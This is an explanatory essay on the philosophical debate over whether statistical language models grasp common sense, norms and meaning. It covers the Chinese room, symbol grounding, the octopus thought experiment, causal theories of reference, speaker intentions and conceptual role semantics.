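# Can Statistical Language Models Grasp Common Sense and Norms? The "Brute Force Versus Understanding" Objection

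## What the dispute is about

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to assign probabilities to what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training, and they write fluently on almost any subject. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether this fluency involves understanding. Critics who raise the brute force objection hold that it comes from the sheer amount of data and computation, not from understanding. The doubt is much older than the technology. Descartes could imagine a machine that produced speech, but not one that gave a fitting answer to whatever people said (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026).

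Much of the argument concerns common sense and norms, and one example involves both. In the talk *Commonsense AI*, the computer scientist Yejin Choi (2021) asked what the headline "Cheeseburger stabbing" could mean. Someone might have stabbed a cheeseburger, a cheeseburger might have stabbed a person or another cheeseburger, or someone might have stabbed someone else in a quarrel over a cheeseburger. Grammar does not help much, because in English the word before "stabbing" can name the victim, the weapon, the place or the cause.

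Readers immediately conclude that a person was stabbed in a quarrel, relying on facts too obvious for a newspaper to print. They know from physical common sense that a burger cannot pierce anything, so it is neither the attacker nor the weapon. They also use social common sense, which includes the moral judgement that stabbing a person is a grave wrong and stabbing a burger is not, so only the attack on a person is news.

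Choi also showed two stories that GPT-3, a text-only model OpenAI released in 2020, generated from the headline. In one, a man stabs a cheeseburger and then himself, and he goes to hospital while the cheeseburger goes to the morgue. In the other, a man stabs someone with a cheeseburger in a fight over ketchup. Both read like passable news copy, but the world they describe does not work like ours. Two samples from an old model don't measure anything, but Choi used them to illustrate her doubt that larger networks alone would ever acquire common sense.

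### How a language model learns

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Take the opening "Police arrested a man who had stabbed a customer with a". A model might assign 0.70 to "knife", 0.12 to "fork", 0.05 to "screwdriver" and 0.0001 to "cheeseburger", and share out the remainder among all other tokens. (These numbers are invented.)

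If the next word in the training text is "knife", the training program computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. The model gave "knife" a probability of 0.70, so the loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. If the model had given it only 0.20, the loss would have been 1.61. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. To write text, the system picks a token from the distribution, appends it and runs again on the longer sequence.

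The tiny probability for "cheeseburger" could reflect something like the knowledge that soft things do not pierce skin, or only the rarity of the phrase "stabbed with a cheeseburger" in print, and the number is the same in either case.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. The result, called a base model, continues a text plausibly but, as Millière and Buckner explain, does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers make it a usable product through post-training, first on examples of good responses to prompts and then on human rankings of its answers, which favour those that people find helpful, honest and harmless. Many developers also use task rewards, which the system earns when its program passes the tests or its sum is correct.

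The redescription fallacy, as Millière and Buckner call it, is the inference that because models learn to predict tokens, they do nothing else and so cannot reason or understand. This inference leaves out post-training, and it mistakes the goal a system was trained to meet for a full account of what the system does. Exposing the fallacy gives no reason to think that models do understand. Millière and Buckner add that a model's plausible chess moves are less remarkable if its training data included thousands of game records.

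How far older arguments apply to current systems also depends on how those systems were trained. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because nothing in its training connects words to the world. Their thought experiment about an octopus is the best-known version of this argument. Systems have changed since then, and in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues use "LLM" (large language model) to include models that process images, computer code and commands to software tools as well as ordinary language. An argument about text alone still applies in full to a text-only base model, but applying it to a system that has also learned from photographs and human feedback requires a further premise, such as that pictures are just more patterns in data.

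Some philosophers now treat plain language models and chatbots trained on feedback as separate cases. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts positions partly by whether they attribute a grasp of meaning to the plain models, the chatbots, or both. His distinctions allow sixteen positions, and he finds defenders for five of them.

### Common sense, and two senses of "normative"

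Common sense is the everyday knowledge of things, people and situations that speakers take for granted and rarely state and, just as importantly, the ability to apply it. Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, describes it as an ability to reason intuitively about everyday situations using background knowledge of how the physical and social world works.

She illustrates this with a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard of two monsters in a tunnel. Viewers see a hostile monster chasing a frightened one, although the two faces are identical. They supply this story themselves, and would drop it at once if they learned that the monsters were practising a dance. Such inferences are defeasible, meaning that they are reasonable given what one knows so far, but a further fact can overturn them. A long list of true statements about the world would therefore not add up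 to common sense, because one must also notice when the usual conclusion no longer holds.

Choi objects to relying on the size of language models, not to using them. People make such inferences on the fly, without first listing and rejecting the alternatives, and she sees word-by-word generation as a promising basis for machines that do the same.

"Normative" has two senses in this debate that are easy to confuse. In the first, words such as "rude", "unfair", "owe" and "must" have normative meaning because they state norms, and understanding them involves understanding something about what people ought to do. The second sense concerns whether words are used correctly. "Cheeseburger" does not state a norm, but someone who points at a salad and calls it a cheeseburger has made a mistake, not just done something unusual. Philosophers call the thesis that words have correct and incorrect uses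 the normativity of meaning, and it applies to "cheeseburger" as much as to "rude".

Explaining how a representation can be wrong is harder than it looks. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a neural state that is triggered by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state represents whatever triggers it, then it represents "fly or bee", and the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a bee. To call this a mistake, one has to say what the state is supposed to detect. A similar question arises about language models. Even if a model applied "rude" in exactly the cases where most people would, a philosopher could still ask what makes those uses correct and not just common.

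### Three claims under one name

People who raise the brute force objection may be making any of three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

One claim is that models lack common sense they can apply, and so fail in ordinary situations. This claim is about particular systems at a particular time. Tests and records of the systems in use are direct evidence for or against it, and a better model can overturn it. The GPT-3 morgue example was fair evidence in 2020 but is weak evidence now. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models reached close to 100% on standard language benchmarks much sooner than researchers had expected, but adds that what such scores reveal about cognition "remains highly disputed".

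The dispute over the scores is largely about whether models achieve them by the wrong means. Test questions or close copies of them may have been in the training data (contamination), or models may use some surface regularity to pick the right answers without having the ability the test is meant to measure (a shortcut). In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case, a machine that converses perfectly by looking up each reply in a gigantic database of all possible exchanges. Language models differ from this machine because they produce text that is absent from their training data, as Millière and Buckner point out, and their capacity to memorise is limited. But a milder worry remains, that models do well close to their training examples and poorly further away. Ordinary test scores cannot settle this, so researchers have to change the questions in ways that defeat a shortcut,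 search the training data, or examine the model's internal workings.

The remaining claim is that no success of this kind could amount to understanding. Its defenders may say that the system has no contact with the things its words are about, or that statistics contain no standard of correct use. They can accept that a system scores perfectly on every test and still deny that it understands. The evidence on this claim is mostly philosophical argument about what meaning and understanding are. Facts about models matter only once an argument has shown why they are relevant.

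Much confusion comes from conflating what a system can do, how it does it, and what understanding is. A critic points to a silly error, the developer corrects it, and the critic replies that the system never understood anything. That position may be consistent, but then the error was never evidence for it. Defenders make the same mistake when they cite a benchmark score in reply to an objection about how the system works or what understanding is.

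### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists have long separated performance, which is what someone does on a task, from competence, the underlying ability that the task is meant to reveal. An example from grammar shows why the difference matters for machines. Suppose a model must choose between "is" and "are" after "The keys on the tables". It can get the right answer either by identifying the subject or by agreeing with the nearest noun. After "The keys to the cabinet", agreeing with the nearest noun gives the wrong answer because "cabinet" is singular, so only this second phrase tests grammar. Millière and Buckner report that modern models generally do well on these harder items, and they take the results as evidence of sensitivity to sentence structure.

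A model can also fail a test of an ability it has. The commentary *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) gives an example. Base models appear unable to say, when asked, whether a sentence is grammatical, but researchers can recover the distinction from the probabilities that the same models assign to sentences. A wrong answer, like a right one, is therefore only provisional evidence about the underlying ability.

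Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, think the dispute is about more than a word. They describe three camps. Some writers freely apply "understanding" to models. Others, the deflationists, want to talk only of statistics and pattern-matching. A third group thinks the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are good. Queloz and Beckmann answer the last two camps with the example of a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient. She can't judge whether to believe the answer from the model's 95% score on a diagnosis benchmark, because shortcuts could produce the same score and because she is asking about an unusual case. She needs to know whether the output follows the causes of the disease or a superficial correlation. A deflationist can describe that difference as one between two kinds of pattern-matching, but Queloz and Beckmann argue that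 this brings back the concept of understanding under another name.

I find it hard to see how the doctor could do without that distinction.

The argument is strong against the view that it doesn't matter how a system reaches its answers, since it shows that the means matter in practice. It is weaker against someone who holds that no statistical system could understand anything, because that person can agree that the doctor should prefer one kind of pattern-matching and still refuse to call it understanding.

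### How researchers have divided

Specialists were split almost evenly when they were first surveyed. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the published results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two recent papers in the field's main venues. They made up about 5% of the researchers who met that condition.

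One statement was that some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computing resources, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. That rose to 67% when the statement was about models that also had access to images or other non-text data. Both versions were about what some possible model could do, not what any model of 2022 did, and Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined.

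The even split may also partly reflect who answered. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association. In a more representative sample, fewer than half might well have agreed. Although about half of respondents agreed with the text-only statement, only 17% thought that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, far fewer than the 47% that respondents had guessed.

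A later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), collected 303 complete responses from linguists, neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists between November 2024 and January 2025. In it, 36% of respondents selected language understanding as a feature of intelligence that current systems lacked. Højer and colleagues interpret this as a change since 2022.

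The comparison is shaky because both the question and the sample differ, and respondents who left an item unticked did not necessarily think the systems had it. In the same list, 47% did not tick embodiment as lacking, though ChatGPT plainly has no body. About 71% of respondents also denied that the systems were intelligent, and more than half found them lacking in reasoning and in generalisation.

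Both surveys predate the models of 2026, and the disagreement has continued since. *Large language models have learned to use language* presents its title as a fact that linguists should acknowledge. In September 2026, Queloz and Beckmann still counted a 2025 work by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna among the deflationist positions.

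## Whether text alone can connect words to the world

The claim that no success by a language model could amount to understanding usually rests on an argument about grounding, which is whatever connects a word or an internal state to the things it is about. A model trained only on text has processed the word "cheeseburger" many thousands of times without any contact with an actual cheeseburger. Sceptics conclude that the word is not about anything when the model produces it, or at least that the model does not grasp what it is about. Three thought experiments published between 1980 and 2020 each added a premise to this argument.

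### The sceptical argument, premise by premise

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't include that detail. The program could give the same answer because its designers, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, had given it information about restaurants. Some researchers said that such a program literally understood the story.

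Searle imagined doing a computer program's work himself, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching some characters to others. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. By following the rules, he passes out characters that happen to be answers to questions about a story, and they are good enough that people outside take him for a native speaker. He still doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding. His premise is that manipulating symbols by shape alone is not understanding, however good the results.

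Some critics reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The system would then be part of him, and since he understands no Chinese, neither does the system. That inference is shaky, because people cannot say how they judge a ball's distance from two flat images on their retinas, yet some part of them works it out. Searle adds that the Chinese-handling part of the man would know only that one squiggle follows another, whereas the English-speaking part knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. But his critics dispute this claim about the Chinese-handling part, so he can't assume it when arguing against them.

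Searle thinks that putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs would make no difference. The man in the room would receive more symbols and send out others, without knowing that some came from the camera or that some moved the legs. His argument therefore applies to every program, not just those that learn from text. He accepts that machines can think, because brains are machines, but he holds that thinking requires causal powers like a brain's and that no program provides them.

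Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned Searle's intuition into a problem that might have a solution. His example is learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that every definition leads to more characters that need defining. People who already have a language might manage it, as code-breakers do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and their knowledge of the world, but someone learning a first language this way would never get started. Harnad assumes that more symbols cannot supply the missing meaning, and concludes that some symbols must connect to things in a non-symbolic way. Until they do, the symbols have only the meaning we give them, like the words in a book.

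Harnad proposed connecting words to the world through the senses. A system would keep internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, which would let it tell one horse from another. It would also learn to detect the features that horses share, which would let it recognise a horse and attach the name. It could then learn other words by description, such as that a zebra is a horse with stripes. Harnad, unlike Searle, thinks that cameras could help. He suggested using neural networks to learn the shared features. Text-only language models are also neural networks, but they learn from tokens and never from images of horses.

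Bender and Koller (2020) supplied the premise about language models. In the summary given in Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. A model trained on text receives only form, so its data never includes the things outside language that form relates to.

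In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. Small talk goes well. When the remaining islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, the octopus can satisfy her with a vague compliment, because she reads meaning into it. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it has no idea what to advise.

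Bender and Koller's bear example has turned out to be a poor prediction of how chatbots behave. Chatbots readily give advice about bears because their training text, unlike the octopus's, includes a great deal written by people who have met bears. A sceptic can answer that the octopus would also have given useful advice if the islanders had often discussed bears, but that the advice would still have meant nothing to it. The conclusion then depends on Bender and Koller's account of meaning rather than on the bear example.

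### Names and the chains behind them

Many replies start from how names work. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) compare ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with Luke, who is taking a logic class and texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, because Gödel proved incompleteness. So Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, and Mandelkern and Linzen ask what Luke has that the ants lack.

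A person can use Peano's name to refer to him without knowing facts about him. Suppose that Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it is false of Peano but true of Gödel. Luke could not tell the two men apart, but when he uses the name "Peano" he is still talking about Peano. The philosopher Saul Kripke used cases like this to argue that a name refers through its history. People first attach the name to someone, in something like a baptism. Others learn it from them, and each later use is linked to that person through a chain of speakers.

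Hilary Putnam made a similar case for ordinary nouns. He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is made of something else, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, speakers on the two planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Their words still refer to different liquids, because each community has always used the word for the liquid around it. Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, they have said something false, so their word "beech" still refers to beeches. This is partly because ordinary speakers defer to experts on trees.

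This view, called externalism, matters for language models because people wrote their training text, using words that already had histories, whereas the ants' tracks are bare shapes. If Luke can join the chain for "Peano" by reading one line, a model trained on that line may be able to join it too. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They count its ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it does, though they do not claim to have proved it. If membership also requires drawing the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", they see no special difficulty, since models are good at learning connections between words.

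Their conclusion covers only whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself refers to anything. Bender and Koller asked instead whether a system could learn the relation between words and things. Both sides could be right, because a name in a system's output might refer to Peano even if the system had no grasp of who he was.

Twin Earth also shows that this kind of reference doesn't explain why a model performs well. If engineers on both planets trained models on texts that matched letter for letter, and ended up with identical weights, then on the externalist view "water" would refer to H₂O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's. But the two models would compute the same things and get the same score on every test. A critic who thinks that models succeed by the wrong means can therefore accept that the chain gives their words reference and still keep that objection.

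### Whether passing on a name takes an intention

Kripke added the condition that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If a man hears about Napoleon, likes the name and gives it to his pet aardvark, his use of it no longer refers to the emperor. An opponent can object that models have no intentions, so the chain breaks when it reaches them.

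Mandelkern and Linzen reply that one demanding version of this condition is false even for people. On that version, speakers refer to a thing only if they intend to refer to whatever fits their substantive beliefs about it. Luke intends to talk about whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but he refers to Peano. The reply doesn't rule out a weaker requirement that speakers intend to use the word as others do, which Luke meets but the aardvark's owner doesn't.

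Rhee describes 2025 work in which Koch argues that proper names and what he calls paradigm terms in a model's output can inherit reference from the training data through a "reference-sustaining mechanism". If such a mechanism reliably carries the use of a name from old text into new text, it is not obvious what a separate intention would add. Jessica Pepp also defends reference without intentions in language models. Emma Borg's view in *Minimal Semantics* (2004) supports this side too, because it ties literal meaning to words and grammar rather than to what the speaker has in mind.

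The mechanism may establish less than its defenders want. A photocopy of Luke's message still refers to Peano, but nobody thinks that the photocopier has referred to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call a similar position bibliotechnism. On this view, models are cultural technologies like books and libraries, and any meaning in their output derives from the meaning of what people wrote. Novel sentences seem to be a problem for this view, since nobody wrote them, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that even entirely new text can owe its meaning to the meaningful text that went into the model. They start with n-gram models, very simple systems that choose each word from counts of which words follow which, and work up to modern ones.

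New names are harder to account for. Suppose a user describes a street of five houses and asks for help with a puzzle about them. The model calls the house with the broken gate "Larkspur" and keeps using the name correctly. Nobody called that house Larkspur before the model did, so no chain leads back from the name to the house. A bibliotechnist can extend the theory to cover such cases, but Lederman and Mahowald think the extended theory is more complex and less predictive than the hypothesis that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions.

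Lederman and Mahowald claim that new names are evidence of intentions for anyone who gives some credence to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. They don't conclude that models have minds. Searle rejected this kind of reasoning in 1980, when he discussed the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that even thermostats can have beliefs. Searle thought any theory with that consequence was false. An interpretationist can reply that we don't need beliefs to explain a thermostat, because "it switches on below 20 degrees" explains everything it does. Lederman and Mahowald argue that an explanation of the new names is worse without beliefs.

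### How training could tie an internal state to the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) look for grounding inside the model as well as in the words it was trained on. Language models compute with vectors (long lists of numbers) rather than the rule-governed symbols Harnad had in mind, so Mollo and Millière ask how a vector could be about anything outside the model. They distinguish five things that people call grounding: links to the senses, relations among words, coordination between people in conversation, links to stored knowledge, and the connection between a representation and what it refers to. Only the last, referential grounding, answers their question.

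Rhee reports that they set two conditions for it. An internal state must have a suitable causal relation to some part of the world, so that it carries information about that part, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. A frog that snaps at a bee shows why function matters. If natural selection preserved the frog's neural state because it led frogs to flies, the state is supposed to detect flies, and the frog has made a mistake.

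Training also selects internal states. Suppose a model gives two answers about the capital of Australia, and a human rater prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" because Canberra is the capital. Training then strengthens whatever in the model produced "Canberra". A fact about Australia is now part of why the model has the states it does, so on this account those states can acquire the function of tracking that fact. Human feedback is Mollo and Millière's main example, but they hold that some models can achieve referential grounding without it in limited domains, and they base this on what researchers have found inside trained models.

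Mollo and Millière conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for connecting a model's words to the world. A model can do without them because text carries information about the world indirectly, through the people who wrote it. Adding a camera is not enough because a state inside the model can vary with the image without having the function of tracking anything. Searle also thought that adding a camera would not produce meaning, but he thought that no program could have meaning of its own. On Mollo and Millière's account, the right training history can provide it.

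The account is harder to defend than the Canberra example suggests, because raters sometimes reward an answer for being confident or flattering. States selected in that way have the function of pleasing raters rather than tracking Australia. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, also doubts that feedback matters much to meaning, because it controls the output without greatly altering the model's internal representations. He notes that earlier GPT models showed similar semantic abilities before developers introduced feedback. This objection is less damaging, because a state's function depends on why it persisted, and feedback can preserve a state while barely changing it.

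Mollo and Millière leave open whether language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what their result is worth if referential grounding isn't meant as evidence of understanding. The result still has some value because it would remove one of the main reasons for saying that models can't understand.

### The argument that outputs are meaningless

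In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". English has two words spelled "bat", one for the animal and one for the piece of sports equipment. Sita sees something in the window, takes it for the animal and says the sentence. The object is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see, so they take her to be talking about a cricket bat. On their interpretation, what she said is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that it is false, since she meant the animal. If so, her intention determined which word she used, even though her listeners had most reason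 to interpret her differently.

Causal chains do not help with this example because both words have long histories and occur in the training text. A model that produces the sentence is therefore linked to two chains, and something has to select one of them. Pronouns pose a similar problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either.

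Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to words that are not ambiguous in this way. A string of letters has no meaning by itself, and people could have adopted many different conventions for it. "Boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the trunk of a car. They argue that the speaker's intention determines which convention is in force, so if a model has no intentions, nothing it produces has a literal meaning.

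This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that chains of use are enough. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye concede that a speaker can sometimes borrow a word's meaning from someone else. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat without knowing which kind it was, and later reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, the earlier speaker's intention fixes what her report means. They consider such cases rare, but they also allow that a model's use of "tall" might take its meaning from the user's prompt. This concession matters more for chatbots than for people. Chatbots nearly always answer somebody, so borrowed meaning could be the normal case for them, as when a cricketer asks how to oil a bat and the answer is about cricket bats.

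Something in the model may also select the right word. Schüle points out that current models represent a word differently in different contexts, so "play" has different vectors in "the children play" and "theatrical play". If the vector for "bat" also differs between the animal and the equipment, and the difference affects what the model writes next, then the model is not neutral between the two. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a vector isn't an intention. But their examples are all about Sita, who has intentions in the full sense, so they can't show that such intentions are necessary.

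Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that models lack intentions, partly because the training data are only text. That reason doesn't apply to systems that also learn from images. An interpretationist impressed by new names such as "Larkspur" will reject the claim that models have no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's output, so their thesis doesn't predict that the output will be less useful or accurate.

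### Solving the problem or going round it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem and do not solve it. They compare two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. The person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or prompt a model and interpret what it produces. Let h stand for the person's situation, including what she knows and wants to find out. P_human(h) is the set of propositions that an idealised reader could draw from the texts, and P_AI(h) is the set that a human interpreter draws from the model's output. The model is sound in that situation if

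P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, if its output yields nothing that the texts do not also support. A hallucination is any proposition that belongs to P_AI(h) but not to P_human(h).

On this definition, a hallucination can be true. If all the reliable texts contain the same mistake, a model that repeats it is sound, and one that corrects it by luck hallucinates. The framework also covers ambiguous prompts. If a cricketer and a zoologist type the same question about cleaning a bat, the model receives the same tokens from both, so to be safe it should give only answers that lie in both of their benchmark sets. Floridi and colleagues therefore treat an ambiguous output as having several candidate interpretations, whereas Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that it has no meaning.

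In the framework, people can connect words to the world through experience, such as seeing that snow is white, but models lack this link. The framework also leaves users to interpret the output. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent grasp of meaning comes from human experience and practice, which already connected the texts to the world.

The mathematics makes the position precise but doesn't prove it, because Floridi and colleagues assumed that the model has no link of its own to the world and that the user supplies the meaning. A defender of causal chains would add a link between the model and the world that runs through the training text. The objection that models lack unmediated access to things would also apply to Luke, who has no unmediated access to Peano.

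Harnad's dictionary suggests a good answer to this comparison. Luke already had a language when he borrowed the name "Peano", and he had learned many of its words in the presence of the things they name. A text-only model would have to borrow every word it uses. Kripke's and Putnam's examples, which are about speakers like Luke, show that a person can borrow a particular word without having encountered the thing it refers to, but they don't settle whether anything could borrow a whole language this way. Mandelkern and Linzen left undecided whether such a system counts as a member of the speech community, and this is the weakest point in the reply from reference.

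Further tests of language models are unlikely to settle this question, because the competing positions rely on theories of meaning that are not findings about the models. Millière and Buckner observe that researchers in these debates hold different, often unstated assumptions about meaning and reference, which determine what evidence they count as relevant. Both sides agree that a text-only model has never seen a bat. An externalist thinks this matters little if the training text came from people whose words have the right history. A follower of Mollo and Millière would want to know which internal states training selected, and why. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a theory in which intentions fix meaning, and Floridi and colleagues need one in which borrowed grounding does not count as the model's own.

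Causal chains also suit some words better than others. The chain for "Peano" could begin with the man himself, and the chain for "water" with samples of the liquid. It is much less clear what the chain for "rude" or "owe" would begin with, and Koch's argument, which is about names and paradigm terms, does not obviously extend to such words. Learning "rude" is in large part learning how it connects with words such as "insult" and "apologise", and training text is full of those connections.

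## Whether meaning can be learned from relations between words

If a word's meaning consisted of its connections with other words, a model trained on text would be learning from the right material. Conceptual role semantics comes close to this view. It holds that a concept gets its meaning from its role in thinking, above all from the inferences that lead to and from it. Ned Block, who also imagined the machine that looks up its replies, set out a well-known version in 1986. One of his examples is the equation f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. A student who learns the equation therefore learns something about all three at once.

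In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) used this view to answer Bender and Koller, who they thought had assumed, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. "Justice" and "wit" are meaningful, though nobody can point at what they name. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing, since no such machine can exist, yet an engineer can explain why nobody will ever build one. Two phrases can also have the same referent but different meanings. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used them without knowing that.

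### A word's role as a set of inferences

Abstract nouns are the easy cases. Piantadosi and Hill also discuss "postage stamp", which seems to get its meaning from the little paper rectangles that everyone can picture. But a country could make its stamps of clear glass, or make them larger than a house for very large parcels, or sell them entirely online. What these stamps have in common is roughly that people pay for them and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered. One could write out part of this role as inferences:

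- If Mia bought a stamp and put it on her letter, she has paid for delivery.
- If a letter has no stamp, the post office may refuse to deliver it.
- If the post office has already cancelled a stamp, it will not pay for another letter.
- If postage has gone up, an old stamp may no longer be enough.

Someone who can draw these inferences will know what to do with a glass stamp, even if she has never seen one. The role also adapts when a related concept changes. Once credit cards became a way of paying, people knew without being told that they could buy stamps with them.

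Text is evidence of such roles because people who have the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces them. In their view, a model that assigns high probability to the statement that people put stamps on letters to have them delivered already has some important pieces of the role of the concept *stamp*.

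That standard is rather low. A model could learn that "affix" and "stamp" occur together and still predict that a letter without a stamp will arrive as usual. Piantadosi and Hill's theory supports this caution, because it holds that a system's meanings depend on how its internal states relate to each other, which nobody can determine from its training data or architecture. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute a similar position to Ellie Pavlick, who argued in 2023 that researchers should settle the question by studying a model's representations, not by thought experiments alone. Piantadosi and Hill also claimed only that the models of 2022 probably had some aspects of meaning, and they accepted criticisms of the models' inference and abstract reasoning.

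### Holism, and the missing links to perception and action

If a word's meaning depends on the whole network, as meaning holists claim, then any change in the network changes every meaning in it. Suppose Nora knows that some post offices sell stamps as codes to write on the envelope, and Tom does not. Their networks differ, so strictly speaking they mean different things by "stamp", and by "letter" and "payment" too. If Tom insists that every stamp is a piece of paper, he isn't disagreeing with Nora, because he is talking about something else. Most people find this consequence absurd.

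A defender could say that only a core of inferences fixes the meaning, such as that a stamp pays for delivery, and that the rest are just beliefs about stamps. But it is hard to say where the core ends. Piantadosi and Hill's discussion of "water" suggests another answer, that meaning comes in degrees. When chemists discovered that water is H₂O, the concept gained connections with hydrogen and oxygen, but the word already had meaning. Nora and Tom likewise share nearly all their inferences about stamps, which may be enough for communication. On this view, people never mean exactly the same thing, only similar things, so the theory needs some measure of similarity.

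Holism, though, raises the same problem for people as for machines. If holism refutes conceptual role semantics, the theory is false of people too, and nobody can use it to defend language models. If similarity between networks is good enough for Nora and Tom, it should be good enough for a model whose network is close to theirs.

Block's own version of the theory is harder for text-only models to satisfy because, as Millière and Buckner point out, it requires a concept's role to mediate between sensory input and behaviour. The role of "rain" then includes how the sight of falling drops leads someone to think that it is raining, and how that thought leads her to take an umbrella. A text-only model has at most the part of the role that lies between perception and action. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* argues that theories based on inference need links to perception and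 action as much as theories based on reference do. When a parent points and says "this is a cat", the child learns to connect an experience with a word, and she needs that connection whichever theory is right.

Piantadosi and Hill answer that appearance and reference are optional parts of a concept's role, and that they matter for some concepts but not others. Bender and Koller's octopus does not know what coconuts look like and could not pick one out, so it lacks part of the role of "coconut", but it still has other parts. Before modern chemistry, people had the concept of water even though they could not have picked it out by its composition.

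This answer works well for "treaty" and "prime number", but much less well for "itchy", because very little of that word's role is left without the sensation. It may not be enough even for "prime number". A person's concept of number belongs to a network of concepts that she also uses to count apples, whereas no part of a text-only model's network has such contact with things. This objection is weaker against systems that process images and operate software, because they have inputs and outputs beyond text, although clicking a button is a narrow kind of action.

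### One structure, many sets of objects

Conceptual roles also have to yield truth conditions, that is, what the world must be like for a sentence to be true. Millière and Buckner list this among the theory's familiar difficulties. A small example shows why relations among words are not enough. Imagine a language with three nouns and one verb, in which a learner finds only these sentences:

- Dax zorp wug.
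- Wug zorp fep.
- Dax zorp fep.

The learner can master the structure completely. "Zorp" puts the three nouns in order, with "dax" at one end and "fep" at the other. But the same structure fits many sets of objects:

| Word | First reading | Second reading | Third reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| dax | the elephant | the mouse | Monday |
| wug | the dog | the dog | Tuesday |
| fep | the mouse | the elephant | Wednesday |
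| zorp | is bigger than | is smaller than | comes before |

All three sentences are true on every reading, even one that swaps the elephant and the mouse, as long as the meaning of "zorp" changes to match.

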